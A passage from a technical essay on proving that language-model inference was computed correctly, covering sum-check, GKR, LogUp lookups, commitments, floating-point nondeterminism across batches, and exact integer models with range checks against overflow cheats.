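Ṽ(z) = Σ [ add(z, a, b)·(Ũ(a) + Ũ(b)) + mult(z, a, b)·Ũ(a)·Ũ(b) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of gates a and b in the earlier layer. At 0/1 points, add(z, a, b) is 1 if gate z adds the values of a and b, and 0 otherwise. The function mult does the same for multiplication, and both extend to other points in the way that B did.

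The verifier has to evaluate add and mult at a random point, which is fast only if the circuit's wiring follows a regular pattern. According to Thaler, existing implementations need a preparation phase that takes time proportional to the circuit's size when the wiring is irregular. Neural networks have very regular wiring, and for their matrix products a prover can use the formula for C̃ directly and skip the individual gates.

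Each round of GKR ends with two claims about the same earlier layer, one for Ũ(a) and one for Ũ(b). If the verifier followed up both separately, the number of claims would double at every layer and reach 2⁶⁴ after 64 layers. GKR therefore merges the two claims into one by using the line through a and b.

For example, suppose the earlier layer is the table C from above, and the two claims are C̃(10, 3) = 85 and C̃(2, 7) = 43. The line (10 − 8t, 3 + 4t) passes through the first point at t = 0 and the second at t = 1. The prover sends the values of C̃ along this line as a polynomial in t,

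h(t) = 74t² + 86t + 85.

The verifier checks that h(0) = 85 and h(1) = 43, draws t = 6, and computes h(6) = 33. The only claim left is C̃(63, 27) = 33. If either original claim was false, h is not the true quadratic along the line and agrees with it at no more than two values of t.

Checking a transformer produces several claims about one table because the model uses the same numbers in several places. For example, a layer normalizes its input and also adds the original input to its own result. Solberg collects the claims about each committed table, then merges them with one more sum-check on a random combination.

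### How the errors add up

The error probabilities add up across layers, as they do across the rounds of one sum-check, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound).

Consider a network with 64 layers, each of which multiplies by a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix and then squares every result, on a batch of 1,024 inputs. The output table has 2²² entries, so choosing the first random point adds 22/|F| to the error. Each matrix product takes 12 rounds with polynomials of degree 2, which adds 24/|F|. Each squaring step takes a sum-check with 22 variables and degree 3 (two for the square and one for a factor that selects the entry), which adds 66/|F|. The total is

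(22 + 64 × 90) / |F| = 5,782 / |F|.

This is about 1 in 370,000 in a 31-bit field, 1 in 4 × 10¹⁴ modulo 2⁶¹ − 1, and 2⁻¹¹¹ in the degree-4 extension of the 31-bit field. The error grows in proportion to the depth.

Ghodsi and colleagues give a looser bound for SafetyNets, 3b·Σnᵢ/p, where b is the batch size and the nᵢ are the layer widths. It grows with the batch size and widths themselves rather than with the number of binary digits needed to write them. For the same network modulo 2⁶¹ − 1, the bound is about 2⁻³¹.

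A real language model needs many more challenges. Solberg reports about 510,000 for a 4,096-token proof of the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B. Even if each challenge had the largest error Sable allows for a sum-check round, 19/|F|, the total error would be only about 2⁻¹⁰¹.

### Steps that are not low-degree polynomials

SafetyNets could check only networks made of additions and multiplications. It used the square as its activation function and took the sum over small regions where image networks often take the maximum. It allowed a final softmax because the prover returned the softmax's inputs and the client computed the rest. Ghodsi and colleagues trained networks of three and four layers under these restrictions that reached 99.4% accuracy on handwritten digits. SafetyNets does not help a customer who wants to check an existing language model, because such a model has exponentials and square roots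 in every layer.

Any function on a finite field is a polynomial, but its degree can be very large. Sable's table for the exponential function has 2²³ entries, or about 8.4 million. A polynomial through all of them could have a degree about that high, and the prover would then have to send about that many numbers in every round of a sum-check.

Building such functions from individual multiplications is also awkward. To count the nonzero entries in a list, Thaler raises each entry to the power p − 1, which gives 0 for zero and 1 for everything else. With p = 2⁶¹ − 1, testing each entry this way takes about 60 layers of multiplications.

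Newer systems use lookup arguments instead. The prover computes the non-linear step as usual, commits to the results as a new table, and proves that every (input, output) pair is a row of a fixed public table. Sable keeps all its fixed functions in a single table of 2²⁶ rows.

Lookups also handle comparisons, which field arithmetic cannot express directly. In a range check, the prover shows that a number lies between 0 and 2ᵏ − 1 by showing that it appears in a list of those numbers. In softmax, Sable subtracts each score from the largest score in its row before looking up the exponential. The table has no rows for negative inputs, so if every lookup succeeds, no score is larger than the claimed maximum. When the model always picks the highest-scoring token, Solberg proves the choice by subtracting every other token's score from the winner's and using range checks to show that no difference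 is negative. Rounding steps use range checks too.

Range proofs, which show directly that committed numbers lie in an interval, are an alternative to fixed tables. *Range-Arithmetic* (Rahimi and Khalaj, 2025) uses them for rounding and for the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Rahimi and Khalaj object that large tables are impractical for a verifier with few resources. This objection applies less to Sable, where the prover commits to the table once and the verifier receives only its value at a random point. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) combines lookups with sum-check to prove every operation in the language models GPT-2 and Gemma 3. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) builds separate proofs for common non-linear functions, and these proofs can be assembled to fit different models.

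### LogUp: comparing sums of reciprocals

The lookup argument in Sable is LogUp, which comes from Haböck (2023), in *Multivariate lookups based on logarithmic derivatives*. Suppose a proof looks up the values a₁, …, a_N in a table with the distinct entries t₁, …, t_M. The prover commits to the number of times mⱼ that each entry occurs and claims that

1/(X − a₁) + … + 1/(X − a_N) = m₁/(X − t₁) + … + m_M/(X − t_M)

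for the variable X. If every aᵢ is in the table, collecting equal terms on the left gives the right-hand side. If some aᵢ is not in the table, the left-hand side has a term with the denominator X − aᵢ and the right-hand side has none, so the two cannot be the same function, whatever multiplicities the prover chose.

The verifier tests the equation at one random X. Multiplying both sides by all the denominators turns it into an equation between polynomials of degree at most N + M − 1, so by the Schwartz-Zippel lemma, a false equation holds at no more than N + M − 1 points.

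Suppose a dishonest prover looks up 2, 7 and 2 in the table 1, 2, 3, 4 modulo 101. It can choose the four multiplicities freely, since nothing requires them to be true counts. This lets it make the equation hold at four values of X of its choice, but no more. (The general bound is six, but here the repeated 2s combine into one term, which lowers it to four.) The cheat works about 4% of the time, provided that the prover has committed to the values and multiplicities before it learns X.

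To look up pairs, the verifier draws another random number β, and both sides replace each pair (u, v) with the single number u + βv. Two different pairs rarely give the same number, again by Schwartz-Zippel. Sable's rows have up to seven entries, and Solberg uses a separate random coefficient for each entry after the first. Using powers of a single β would raise the error bound from about 2⁻⁹³ to about 2⁻⁹⁰.

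Even 2⁻⁹³ is far above the 2⁻¹²⁰ or so for a sum-check round, because the numerator grows with the number of lookups.

The prover still has to show that the two sums are equal, and sum-check handles polynomials, not reciprocals. Haböck's original protocol has the prover commit to extra tables for the reciprocals. Papini and Haböck (2023), in *Improving logarithmic derivative lookups using GKR*, avoid this by adding the fractions in pairs, using

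a/b + c/d = (ad + cb) / (bd).

Numerators and denominators then involve only additions and multiplications. The pairs form a tree that ends in a single fraction, and GKR can prove the tree layer by layer. The prover has to commit to only one extra table, the list of multiplicities. For 2ⁿ fractions, the additional error is at most n(3n + 1)/(2|F|). For a billion fractions (n = 30), this bound is 1,365/|F|.

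### Too many lookups

LogUp is sound only if the number of lookups is smaller than the field's characteristic, and using a larger extension field does not remove this limit. The characteristic is the number of 1s that must be added together to get 0. It is p for the integers modulo p and for all their extensions. Suppose the dishonest prover looks up 7 101 times instead of once. Together these lookups contribute 101/(X − 7), which is zero modulo 101, so the forbidden value disappears from the equation and the test passes for every X.

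Language models exceed this limit in a 31-bit field. Proving Qwen2.5-32B's computation on a 16,384-token sequence takes about 7 × 10¹¹ lookups, which is more than 300 times p. Solberg splits them into at least 650 groups of no more than 2³⁰ lookups, each with its own list of multiplicities, so that no group can contain p copies of the same lookup.

Eagen and Haböck (2024) avoid this limit in *Bypassing the characteristic bound in logUp*. After the prover has fixed the looked-up values, the verifier draws a random α, and the numerators change from 1, 1, 1, … to 1, α, α², …. If the 101 copies of 7 come first, their combined numerator is 1 + α + … + α¹⁰⁰, which modulo 101 is zero only for α = 1. The method works in any finite field, even one of characteristic 2. However, the multiplicities become arbitrary field elements instead of small counts, and the random α adds another term to the error.

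### Settling the last claims

At the end of the chain, the verifier has claims about three kinds of table: the prompt, the weights, and the intermediate results that the prover committed to for the lookups.

In SafetyNets, the client has the input and the weights, so it evaluates their extensions itself. A language model first replaces each token with its row in an embedding table, which is part of the weights. This lookup is also a matrix product, S·E, where E is the embedding table and S has one row per token, with a 1 in the column for that token and zeros elsewhere. Sum-check turns a claim about the result into a claim about S and a claim about E. The verifier computes S̃, the extension of S, at the required point directly from the prompt. For 4,096 tokens, this takes only 4,096 terms because the other entries of S are zero.

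The same method covers the generated text. After the reply is complete, a single pass over the whole text computes the scores at every position. Solberg proves that this pass was computed correctly and that each generated token follows from the scores before it. The verifier knows all of these tokens too.

For the weights, the verifier needs a value such as B̃(5, 3), which can depend on every entry of B. The hash tree described earlier lets the prover reveal only individual blocks of weights, so the verifier would have to read all of them to compute this value. A polynomial commitment instead lets the prover open the polynomial at a random point.

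To commit to a list of N weights in Sable, the prover treats them as the coefficients of a one-variable polynomial and evaluates it at 2N points. Two different polynomials of degree below N agree at fewer than N points, so changing a single weight changes more than half of the 2N values. The prover then hashes these values into a tree, whose root fixes the weights.

To open the commitment, the prover repeatedly folds the list in half. For B, the list is 5, 6, 7, 8. Fixing z = 3 combines neighbouring entries:

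(1 − 3)·5 + 3·6 = 8 and (1 − 3)·7 + 3·8 = 10.

Fixing y = 5 then gives (1 − 5)·8 + 5·10 = 18, the value of B̃(5, 3) from the first example. The 2N evaluations fold in a matching way, so the prover can commit to shorter and shorter lists. The verifier can then check at random positions that each list follows from the one before. BaseFold, the scheme Sable actually uses, draws new challenges for the folds and uses another sum-check to move the original claim to the new point.

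Checking a network produces many claims of this kind. Sable uses random coefficients to combine them all, including those about the lookup tables and the committed intermediate results, into a single opening.

Opening a commitment also leaks information. Each Sable proof reveals the encoded weights at 153 random positions (four values at each, for every list), and the encoding is the same in every proof. Solberg estimates that someone could recover all the weights by linear algebra from about 19,000 proofs, so the system suits only models whose weights are already public. FlashProve's hiding commitment avoids this leak, but according to Solberg it can be used for at most 688,127 batches.

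### What depends on cryptography

Thaler distinguishes an interactive proof, which is sound against any prover, from an interactive argument, which is sound only against provers with realistic computing power. SafetyNets is an interactive proof, because its soundness relies only on the limit on how many roots a polynomial can have.

Replacing the client's copy of the weights with a commitment turns the proof into an argument. If a provider could find two different inputs with the same hash, it could open the same commitment in two ways. The sum-checks would not help, because they only lead to a claim about whatever the commitment contains. The lookups also depend on the commitment, since the hash tree prevents the prover from changing the looked-up values after seeing X. Rahimi and Khalaj use commitments that rely on discrete logarithms being hard to compute, but a large quantum computer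 could compute them. The Fiat-Shamir transform adds the assumption that the hash function behaves like a random one.

In Sable, the commitment also accounts for the largest error. The table shows how likely each kind of challenge is to let a false claim through. The last column includes the effect of Sable's proof-of-work puzzles.

| Challenge | Error per attempt | Error counting the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
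| One sum-check or GKR round | 2⁻¹¹⁹·⁷ | no puzzle |
| Random point for the LogUp equation | 2⁻⁹²·⁹ | 2⁻¹⁰³·⁹ |
| 153 random positions in the commitment | 2⁻⁷³·⁴ | 2⁻¹⁰³·⁴ |

The error for the 153 positions also relies on less settled mathematics. Solberg knows of no published theorem that covers Sable's exact way of combining lists of different lengths and folding them twice between commitments, and instead builds the argument from theorems about simpler cases. Those theorems give an error term of about 2⁻¹⁶⁴, which is small enough that a somewhat worse bound would still be acceptable. But a gap in the reasoning would affect the link between the proof and the committed weights, even if every sum-check were sound.

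## Where floating-point arithmetic breaks the bound

Every bound so far assumes arithmetic in a finite field, but a provider's GPUs compute in floating point. The same protocols fail if the prover and verifier simply run them on floating-point numbers. A verifier that requires exact equality rejects honest provers, but if it allows small differences, it can accept false claims with large errors.

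### Rounding breaks the algebra

Because bfloat16 rounds 256 + 1 back to 256, the result of a sum depends on where the brackets go:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

Other laws of arithmetic fail too. In bfloat16, 3 × (256 + 1) = 768, while 3 × 256 + 3 × 1 = 772, because bfloat16 numbers of that size are 4 apart. Some numbers have no inverse. The two bfloat16 numbers closest to 1/61 give about 0.996 and 1.008 when multiplied by 61, and no bfloat16 number gives exactly 1. Chen, Cheon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Verifiable Computing for Approximate Computation* that numbers with rounded multiplication no longer form a field.

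The proof that a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots also fails. It relies on a product being zero only when one of its factors is zero, but 10⁻³⁰ × 10⁻³⁰ = 0 in bfloat16 because 10⁻⁶⁰ is too small for the format.

Sum-check depends on these laws in every round. Suppose g(0,0) = 256, g(0,1) = 0, g(1,0) = 1 and g(1,1) = 1. An honest prover that adds the four values in this order in bfloat16 gets H = 256. Its first message has p₁(0) = 256 + 0 = 256 and p₁(1) = 1 + 1 = 2. The verifier adds these two numbers, gets 258, and rejects, only because the two sides grouped the same four values differently.

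GPUs are more precise than this example. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that they add up a matrix product in a 32-bit format and round to bfloat16 only when they store the result. The 32-bit format has 24 significant binary digits, so the problem returns at 2²⁴, where 16,777,216 + 1 = 16,777,216. The final rounding can also magnify a tiny difference. If one order of addition gives 256.99997 and another gives 257.00003, the GPU stores 256 for the first and 258 for the second.

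Keeping every digit would avoid rounding, but each multiplication can double the number of digits, so Chen and colleagues consider rounding unavoidable in neural networks. In their example, the proof systems of the time could certify that 1.11 × 2.22 = 2.4642, but not that the answer rounds to 2.46.

### The same model and prompt can give different results

Even a verifier that accepted rounding as part of the computation would have to know which rounded computation the server ran. A server processes several requests together in a batch to save time. The batch size changes the shape of the tables that the GPU multiplies, and the GPU's software picks a kernel (a program for one operation) to suit that shape. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that different batch sizes make kernels split long sums into different blocks. Because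 the grouping affects the rounding, a customer's answer can depend on how busy the server was.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured this effect on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. They ran each token sequence alone and in a batch of 32. At each of 32,640 positions, they recorded the gap between the two highest-scoring tokens and checked whether batching changed which token scored highest. They also ran every sequence alone twice, and the highest-scoring token at each position was the same in both runs.

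| Format | Stored significand bits | Smallest nonzero change in the gap | 99.9% of changes are at most | Winners changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | 23 | 0.000001 | 0.000055 | 0 |
| 16-bit float (fp16) | 10 | 0.0078 | 0.047 | 45 |
| bfloat16 | 7 | 0.0625 | 0.375 | 320 |

The smallest nonzero change was 8 times larger in bfloat16 than in fp16, and 8,192 times larger in fp16 than in the 32-bit format. These ratios are 2³ and 2¹³, as expected from the differences in the number of stored fraction bits. In both 16-bit formats, about half of the changes were zero because the underlying error was so small that rounding removed it.

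In bfloat16, batching changed the highest-scoring token about 1% of the time, and a single changed token can alter the rest of an answer. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also fine-tuned the model on school maths problems and had it answer 256 of them, always picking the highest-scoring token. Raising the batch size from 1 to 32 changed 53.8% of the answers. About 197 of 30,000 token choices (0.65%) changed, and the average answer had 119 tokens. If changes at different tokens are independent, the chance that an average answer changes is 1 − 0.9935¹¹⁹, or about 54%, which matches the measurement. At the same rate, fewer than 1 in 600 answers of 1,000 tokens would stay the same.

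The changes happen where two tokens have nearly equal scores. *MarginGate* (2026) reports no measurable drift in the model's stored intermediate results before the first changed token. Rechecking only these close choices, about 19% of the total for Llama-3.1-8B, made whole answers reproducible.

### Randomness or unrecorded conditions

Sources disagree about how much of this variation is truly random. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that even repeated runs on one GPU can differ, and attributes this to thread scheduling and atomic additions. In an atomic addition, many parallel threads add their results to the same memory cell in whatever order they finish. That order depends on things like memory traffic and temperature, so nobody can reproduce it.

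However, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argues in a 2025 post, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that a typical run of a language model contains no atomic additions. It attributes most of the variation to changing server load, which changes the batch size, and notes that servers using CPUs have the same problem.

Cankaya's experiments support this view. Repeated runs agreed in every bit, even on different cards of the same type, when the GPU type, software versions, number format, division of work between GPUs and batch size were fixed. The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to integers. Cankaya traced the variation in one of them, a version of Qwen3-8B, to a kernel that used atomic additions, and the variation disappeared with a different kernel. The number of other requests in a batch affected the result, but their text never did.

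So the native run is usually a deterministic function, but it has more inputs than the claim y = F(W, x, r) lists. It should read

y = F(W, x, r, c),

where c stands for the conditions of the run. They include:

- **The type of GPU.** The circuits that multiply matrices add products in fixed groups, and the grouping differs between generations. The floating-point standard also does not fix the rounding of exponentials, so chips use their own approximations. Cankaya found that these differ from the correctly rounded value by up to two units in the last digit.
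- **The software.** Major updates of the kernel library changed the model's intermediate results by 1% to 5%.
- **The batch size and text length.** These affect which kernel the software picks, and the pattern is hard to predict.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty show that the effect of batch size is erratic. For 384-token sequences, about 54% of the gaps changed when the batch size went from 1 to 8 or 16, but none changed at 32. For 512-token sequences, none changed at any of these batch sizes, so a provider that tested only that length would wrongly conclude that its system was reproducible. On an Apple computer, the same operation gave identical results regardless of batching, so the dependence comes from how the software organizes its sums and is not inevitable in floating point.

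An exact proof about a fixed function therefore fails for many honest runs. Song describes a provider that serves customers in bfloat16 or an 8-bit format and then tries to prove the integer version of the model. On long texts, or when the choice between tokens is close, the two versions can disagree, and the honest provider then has no valid proof for the answer it sent. In the maths test above, changing the batch size alone altered more than half of the answers. The failures also leak information, because whether a proof exists depends on the model's hidden intermediate values.

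One remedy is to record c. Cankaya notes that everything in c except the batch size stays nearly constant while a server is running, so the provider would only have to log one extra integer per pass through the model. If c isn't recorded, a dishonest provider can blame rounding for differences caused by modified software or by extra, unreported work in the batch. Another remedy is to use kernels that always add in the same order, but these can be slower. *LLM-42* (2026) measured one at 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for the ordinary kernel.

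Both remedies make the run a single function again, but its operations still round, so the polynomial identities still fail.

### A finite field has no notion of closeness

In a finite field, the size of a mismatch does not indicate the size of the error that caused it, so the verifier cannot stay in the field and simply accept small mismatches.

In the earlier Freivalds example modulo 101, one entry of C was wrong by 1, and the two sides of the check differed by r₂. As r₂ runs through the field, this difference takes every value from 0 to 100 exactly once. The same would be true if the entry were wrong by 40, but the values would come in a different order.

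Suppose the verifier accepts any mismatch between −5 and 5. Then 11 of the 101 possible values of r₂ pass, both for a rounding error of 1 and for a fraudulent error of 40. An honest prover still fails 89% of the time, and a dishonest prover's chance of success rises from 1% to 11%.

A larger field does not help. Modulo 2⁶¹ − 1, a verifier that accepted mismatches of up to a million in either direction would accept an honest prover's rounding error about once in a trillion attempts. To accept honest provers reliably, it would have to accept nearly every mismatch, so it would also accept nearly every false result.

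Bitan and colleagues point out that approximate equality only makes sense where there is a suitable distance. If we measure distance between the integers modulo 101 around a circle, 50 and 51 are neighbours, but multiplying both by 57 gives 22 and 79, which are 44 steps apart. For a finite field, Bitan and colleagues use the distance that is 0 for equal elements and 1 for all others. With this distance and no tolerance, their approximate protocol is the classical one.

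A proof in a finite field can still allow for rounding, but it has to check the size of the error before multiplying it by a random challenge. The prover can commit to the rounding error as a separate number, use the range checks described earlier to show that this number is small, and then include it in an exact equation. This works only if the proof also determines the exact value that was rounded.

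### Small values over the real numbers

Over the real numbers, if the verifier draws its challenges between 0 and 1, multiplying by a challenge never makes an error larger. But it can make the error small enough to fit within the tolerance.

The polynomial xᵈ has a single root, at 0, and a random real number between 0 and 1 hits it with probability zero. With a tolerance δ, however, the polynomial counts as zero whenever xᵈ ≤ δ, which means x ≤ δ^(1/d). This happens with probability

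δ^(1/d).

For a tolerance of one in a million, the probability is 0.1% when d = 2, 1% when d = 3 and 50% when d = 20. It can't be much higher for any other polynomial in one variable that reaches 1 somewhere on the interval, because an inequality Evgeny Remez proved in 1936 limits it to 4δ^(1/d).

With many variables, things get much worse. Consider the product

x₁x₂⋯x₃₀,

where the verifier draws each variable uniformly between 0 and 1. The product reaches 1 when every variable is 1, but it is usually tiny.

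To find out how often it falls below 10⁻⁶, take logarithms. The product is below 10⁻⁶ exactly when the 30 numbers −ln xᵢ add up to more than ln 10⁶, which is about 13.8. Each −ln xᵢ exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ. Waiting times between random events have the same distribution when the events arrive at an average rate of one per minute. The question is therefore whether the 30th event takes more than 13.8 minutes to arrive, or in other words, whether fewer than 30 events arrive in that time. The number of arrivals follows a Poisson distribution, which gives

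Pr[ x₁x₂⋯x₃₀ < δ ] = δ · (1 + L + L²/2! + … + L²⁹/29!), where L = ln(1/δ).

For δ = 10⁻⁶, the polynomial's value is below δ at 99.989% of random points. At half of all random points, it is below about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³. Over the integers modulo 2⁶¹ − 1, the same polynomial is zero at a random point with probability at most about 30/2⁶¹, or 1 in 8 × 10¹⁶.

The product matters for proofs because it is the multilinear extension of a table with 2³⁰ entries, where the last entry is 1 and the rest are 0. So if two tables differ only in their last entry, and by 1, their extensions differ by exactly this product. Evaluating the extensions at a random point almost always reveals the difference in a large finite field, but almost never does with real numbers between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of one in a million.

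### How a liar uses this in sum-check

In the earlier example of a lie modulo 101, the liar's first message differed from the honest one by x. If the liar does the same over the real numbers, an error of 1 in the total becomes an error of r₁ after the first challenge. The liar's next message differs from the honest one by r₁x, so the error becomes r₁r₂ after the second challenge. Each message is fully consistent with the one before it, so the liar doesn't rely on the verifier's tolerance for error until the final check.

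After 30 rounds, the error is r₁r₂⋯r₃₀. If the verifier allows a mismatch of up to 10⁻⁶ in its last check, it accepts the lie 99.989% of the time. In a finite field, the same strategy succeeds only if one of the challenges is exactly 0.

The earlier matrix product, with an inner dimension of 8,192, takes only 13 rounds. But its messages can have degree 2, so the liar can make them differ from the correct ones by a multiple of x² instead of x. The final error is then (r₁r₂⋯r₁₃)², which is below 10⁻⁶ whenever r₁r₂⋯r₁₃ is below 10⁻³. This happens 97.5% of the time. The exact protocol in a 31-bit field would miss the same lie with a probability of at most 1 in 82 million.

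To catch the 30-round lie 99% of the time, the verifier would need a tolerance of about 6 × 10⁻²⁰. Double-precision numbers near 1 are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so rounding error alone would usually exceed that tolerance. Bitan and colleagues recover useful bounds for sum-check by drawing challenges from the unit circle in the complex plane and using extra digits of precision. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) does the same for whole circuits.

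High degree is not the only cause of the problem. Slote, Volberg and Zhang (2023), in *A Dimension-Free Remez-Type Inequality on the Polytorus*, give an example of degree 2,

1 − (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²),

on the ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. It equals 1 at the centre and 0 on the surface. A ball of radius t contains only a fraction tⁿ of the full ball's volume, so in high dimensions almost every point lies close to the surface. With n = 1,000, the polynomial is at most 0.01 at 99.3% of all points.

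Slote and colleagues conclude that no general inequality like Remez's can hold with the same constants in every dimension if it depends only on the volume of the region where the polynomial is small. Bitan and colleagues cite this example when they say that no useful approximate version of the Schwartz-Zippel lemma exists for several variables. The original lemma avoids this problem because its bound, d/|S|, does not depend on the number of variables.

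### What survives for a single matrix product

Freivalds' check still works over the real numbers, but its guarantee is different. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) draws the entries of the test vector r from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The verifier again compares A(Br) with Cr, but accepts if every entry agrees to within δ.

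As before, let D = AB − C be the matrix of errors. Entry i of Dr adds up the random numbers, each multiplied by an entry from row i of D. A sum of independent normal variables is also normal. This one has mean 0 and standard deviation s, where

s = √(Dᵢ₁² + Dᵢ₂² + … + Dᵢₙ²)

is the length of the error row. The bell curve is highest at 0, where its height is 1/(s√(2π)). The probability of landing between −δ and δ is therefore at most the interval's width times this height:

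2δ / (s√(2π)) ≈ 0.8 · δ/s.

The check passes only if every row stays within the tolerance, so the bound applies to the longest error row. The check uses each random number only to the first power and never multiplies two of them together, so the error cannot shrink as it does in sum-check. The bound also does not depend on the size of the matrix.

The chance of missing an error depends on how large the error is compared with the tolerance. The verifier can repeat the check with fresh vectors, and the chances of missing the error each time multiply. The last column of the table gives the number of vectors needed to reduce the overall chance to 2⁻⁴⁰.

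| Tolerance ÷ length of error row | Chance that one vector misses the error | Vectors needed for 2⁻⁴⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.08% | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 6 |
| 0.1 | 8% | 11 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 29 |
| 1 | 68% | 73 |

In a finite field, the verifier can make the chance of missing an error as small as needed by choosing a larger field. In floating-point arithmetic, the size of honest rounding errors limits how small δ can be. An honest prover's rounding errors also form rows of D, and a row of length e produces a normally distributed entry in the check with standard deviation e. With 4,096 rows and six test vectors, each check involves 24,576 comparisons. For an honest prover to fail fewer than one in 2²⁰ checks, δ has to be about 6.6 times e.

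In the matrix product from Qwen2.5-32B, each row of the result has 27,648 entries. If they all lie between 1 and 2, rounding to bfloat16 changes each entry by up to 1/256, with a standard deviation of about 0.0023. The error row from an honest computation then has length 0.0023 × √27,648, or about 0.37, which requires a tolerance of about 2.5.

With that tolerance, if a dishonest prover changes a single entry by 1, a check with one test vector misses the change about 98% of the time, whereas Freivalds' check modulo a large prime would almost certainly catch it. The floating-point check is much better at catching savings that affect the whole computation. If the prover saves work with cruder weights and every entry is off by around 5%, each row of the error matrix has a length of about 13 and stays within the tolerance only about 15% of the time. To pass, all 4,096 rows have to do so at once,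 which is practically impossible unless their errors are closely related.

It also covers only one matrix product at a time, and an error within the tolerance in one layer can grow in later ones. With sum-check, the verifier wouldn't need the matrices, but the products of challenges that hide errors would return.

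## First position: serve an integer model and prove it exactly

Solberg responds to these problems by removing floating point from the model. A proof is about a particular function, and floating-point inference defines one only if someone records the conditions of every run. Solberg instead defines a function, F_O, in which every step is exact integer arithmetic, including the rounding and the choice of each token. The provider uses F_O to answer customers, then proves that it computed F_O correctly. Integer equations carry over to a finite field, so sum-check and the other random-point checks keep their full guarantees. Solberg regards approximate checking of a floating-point run as addressing a different question.

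Integers also remove the batching problem. Integer addition gives the same total in any order, so the batch size, the kernel and the type of GPU no longer affect the answer. The extra input c is no longer needed, and the claim is again y = F(W, x, r).

### Fractions as integers

Integer models store fractions in fixed point, as an integer times a power of two. With a scale of 1/64, the integer 90 stands for 90/64, or about 1.41.

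Suppose a row of activations (the numbers a network computes as it runs) is (1.4, −0.5) and a column of weights is (0.6, 0.9). Multiplying by 64 and rounding gives (90, −32) and (38, 58). The matrix product needs the sum

90 × 38 + (−32) × 58 = 1,564.

Each product is in units of 1/64 × 1/64 = 1/4,096, so the sum, 1,564, stands for about 0.382. The exact answer is 0.39. To return to units of 1/64, the model divides 1,564 by 64 and rounds the result, 24.4375, to 24, which stands for 0.375.

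The addition itself involves no rounding because all the products have the same unit. Solberg guarantees this by using one scale for each row of activations and one for each column of weights. The activations and weights are integers from −127 to 127 when they enter a matrix product. Between layers, the model uses 24-bit integers for more precision.

### Proving that a number was rounded correctly

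Division in the field does not round. In Sable's field, where p = 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1 = 2,130,706,433, dividing 1,564 by 64 gives 1,198,522,393, because 64 times that number leaves a remainder of 1,564 when divided by p.

The prover instead supplies the rounded result c and shows that the remainder is in the right range:

0 ≤ 1,564 + 32 − 64c < 64.

Adding 32, half of 64, rounds the result to the nearest integer instead of down. For c = 24, the expression in the middle is 60, which is allowed. For c = 23 it is 124, and for c = 25 it is −4, so neither passes. A range check proves the inequality, so rounding is now part of the exact claim and the verifier needs no tolerance.

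### Overflow modulo p

Over the integers, only c = 24 passes this test. Modulo p, there are 63 other solutions, one for each of the other remainders. For example, a dishonest prover could send

c = 33,292,312.

Multiplying this by 64 gives 2,130,707,968, which is p + 1,535. In the field, the expression in the test is therefore 1,596 − 1,535 = 61, and the range check passes. But this c stands for about 520,192 instead of 0.375. Sum-check would not detect the error, because the equation is true modulo p.

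Sable prevents this with a second range check, on c. For this division, c must lie between −2²³ and 2²³ − 1, or roughly ±8.4 million. Every false solution is more than 33 million from zero, so only 24 passes.

If two integers are equal modulo p, they differ by a multiple of p. If the proof also shows that they differ by less than p, that multiple must be zero, so the integers are equal. Every equation in the proof therefore needs proved bounds on the numbers in it.

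These bounds are tight in Sable's 31-bit field, where a single entry of a matrix product can already reach about a quarter of p. Several steps of a transformer would exceed p if the prover wrote them as single equations:

| Quantity | Largest size | How Sable handles it |
|---|---|---|
| One entry of a matrix product | 2²⁹ | It fits |
| Sum of the softmax weights over 2²⁰ tokens | 2³⁰ | It fits |
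| Weighted sum in attention over 2²⁰ tokens | 2³⁷ | Adds blocks of 4,096 tokens and rounds each block |
| That weighted sum times a reciprocal | 2⁴⁰ | Splits one factor into two parts |
| Random number times total probability, in sampling | 2⁶⁰ | Multiplies in 10-bit digits, with carries |

The equations can easily miss a case. While developing Sable, Solberg ran a randomized search and found false results that they would have accepted, in steps that multiply by a power of two instead of dividing. Sable now also checks the size of the input to those steps, and a test confirms that it rejects the false results.

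### Softmax, normalization and sampling in integers

Sable replaces every non-linear function with a table of integers. For softmax, the table gives each exponential as a whole number out of 1,024. For scores that are 0, 1 and 2 below the highest, the entries are

1,024, 377 and 139,

which add up to 1,540. Their shares are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, very close to the exact softmax. A token whose score is more than about 7.6 below the highest gets a weight of exactly zero, because 1,024 · exp(−7.6) is only about half a unit.

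The model then divides by 1,540 by multiplying by a reciprocal from another table. This table covers only the numbers from 2¹⁵ to 2¹⁶, so the model first multiplies 1,540 by 32 to get 49,280. The table entry for 49,280 is 2³²/49,280, or about 87,154, and a later shift corrects for the powers of two.

Normalization works in a similar way. The model adds up the squares of the entries in a row, plus 1 so that the total is never zero. To find one over the square root of the total, it scales the total into the range from 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁶ by dividing or multiplying by a power of four, whose square root is a power of two. For instance, 130,050 becomes 32,512 after division by 4, and 2 becomes 32,768 after multiplication by 2¹⁴.

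Overflow could confuse these two cases. Solberg points out that

130,050 × 2¹⁴ = p + 32,767,

so in the field the product is just 32,767. A dishonest prover could use this to treat 130,050 as a total of about 2, which would make the row's scale wrong by a factor of about 255. Another range check rules this out by allowing multiplication only for totals below 2¹⁶.

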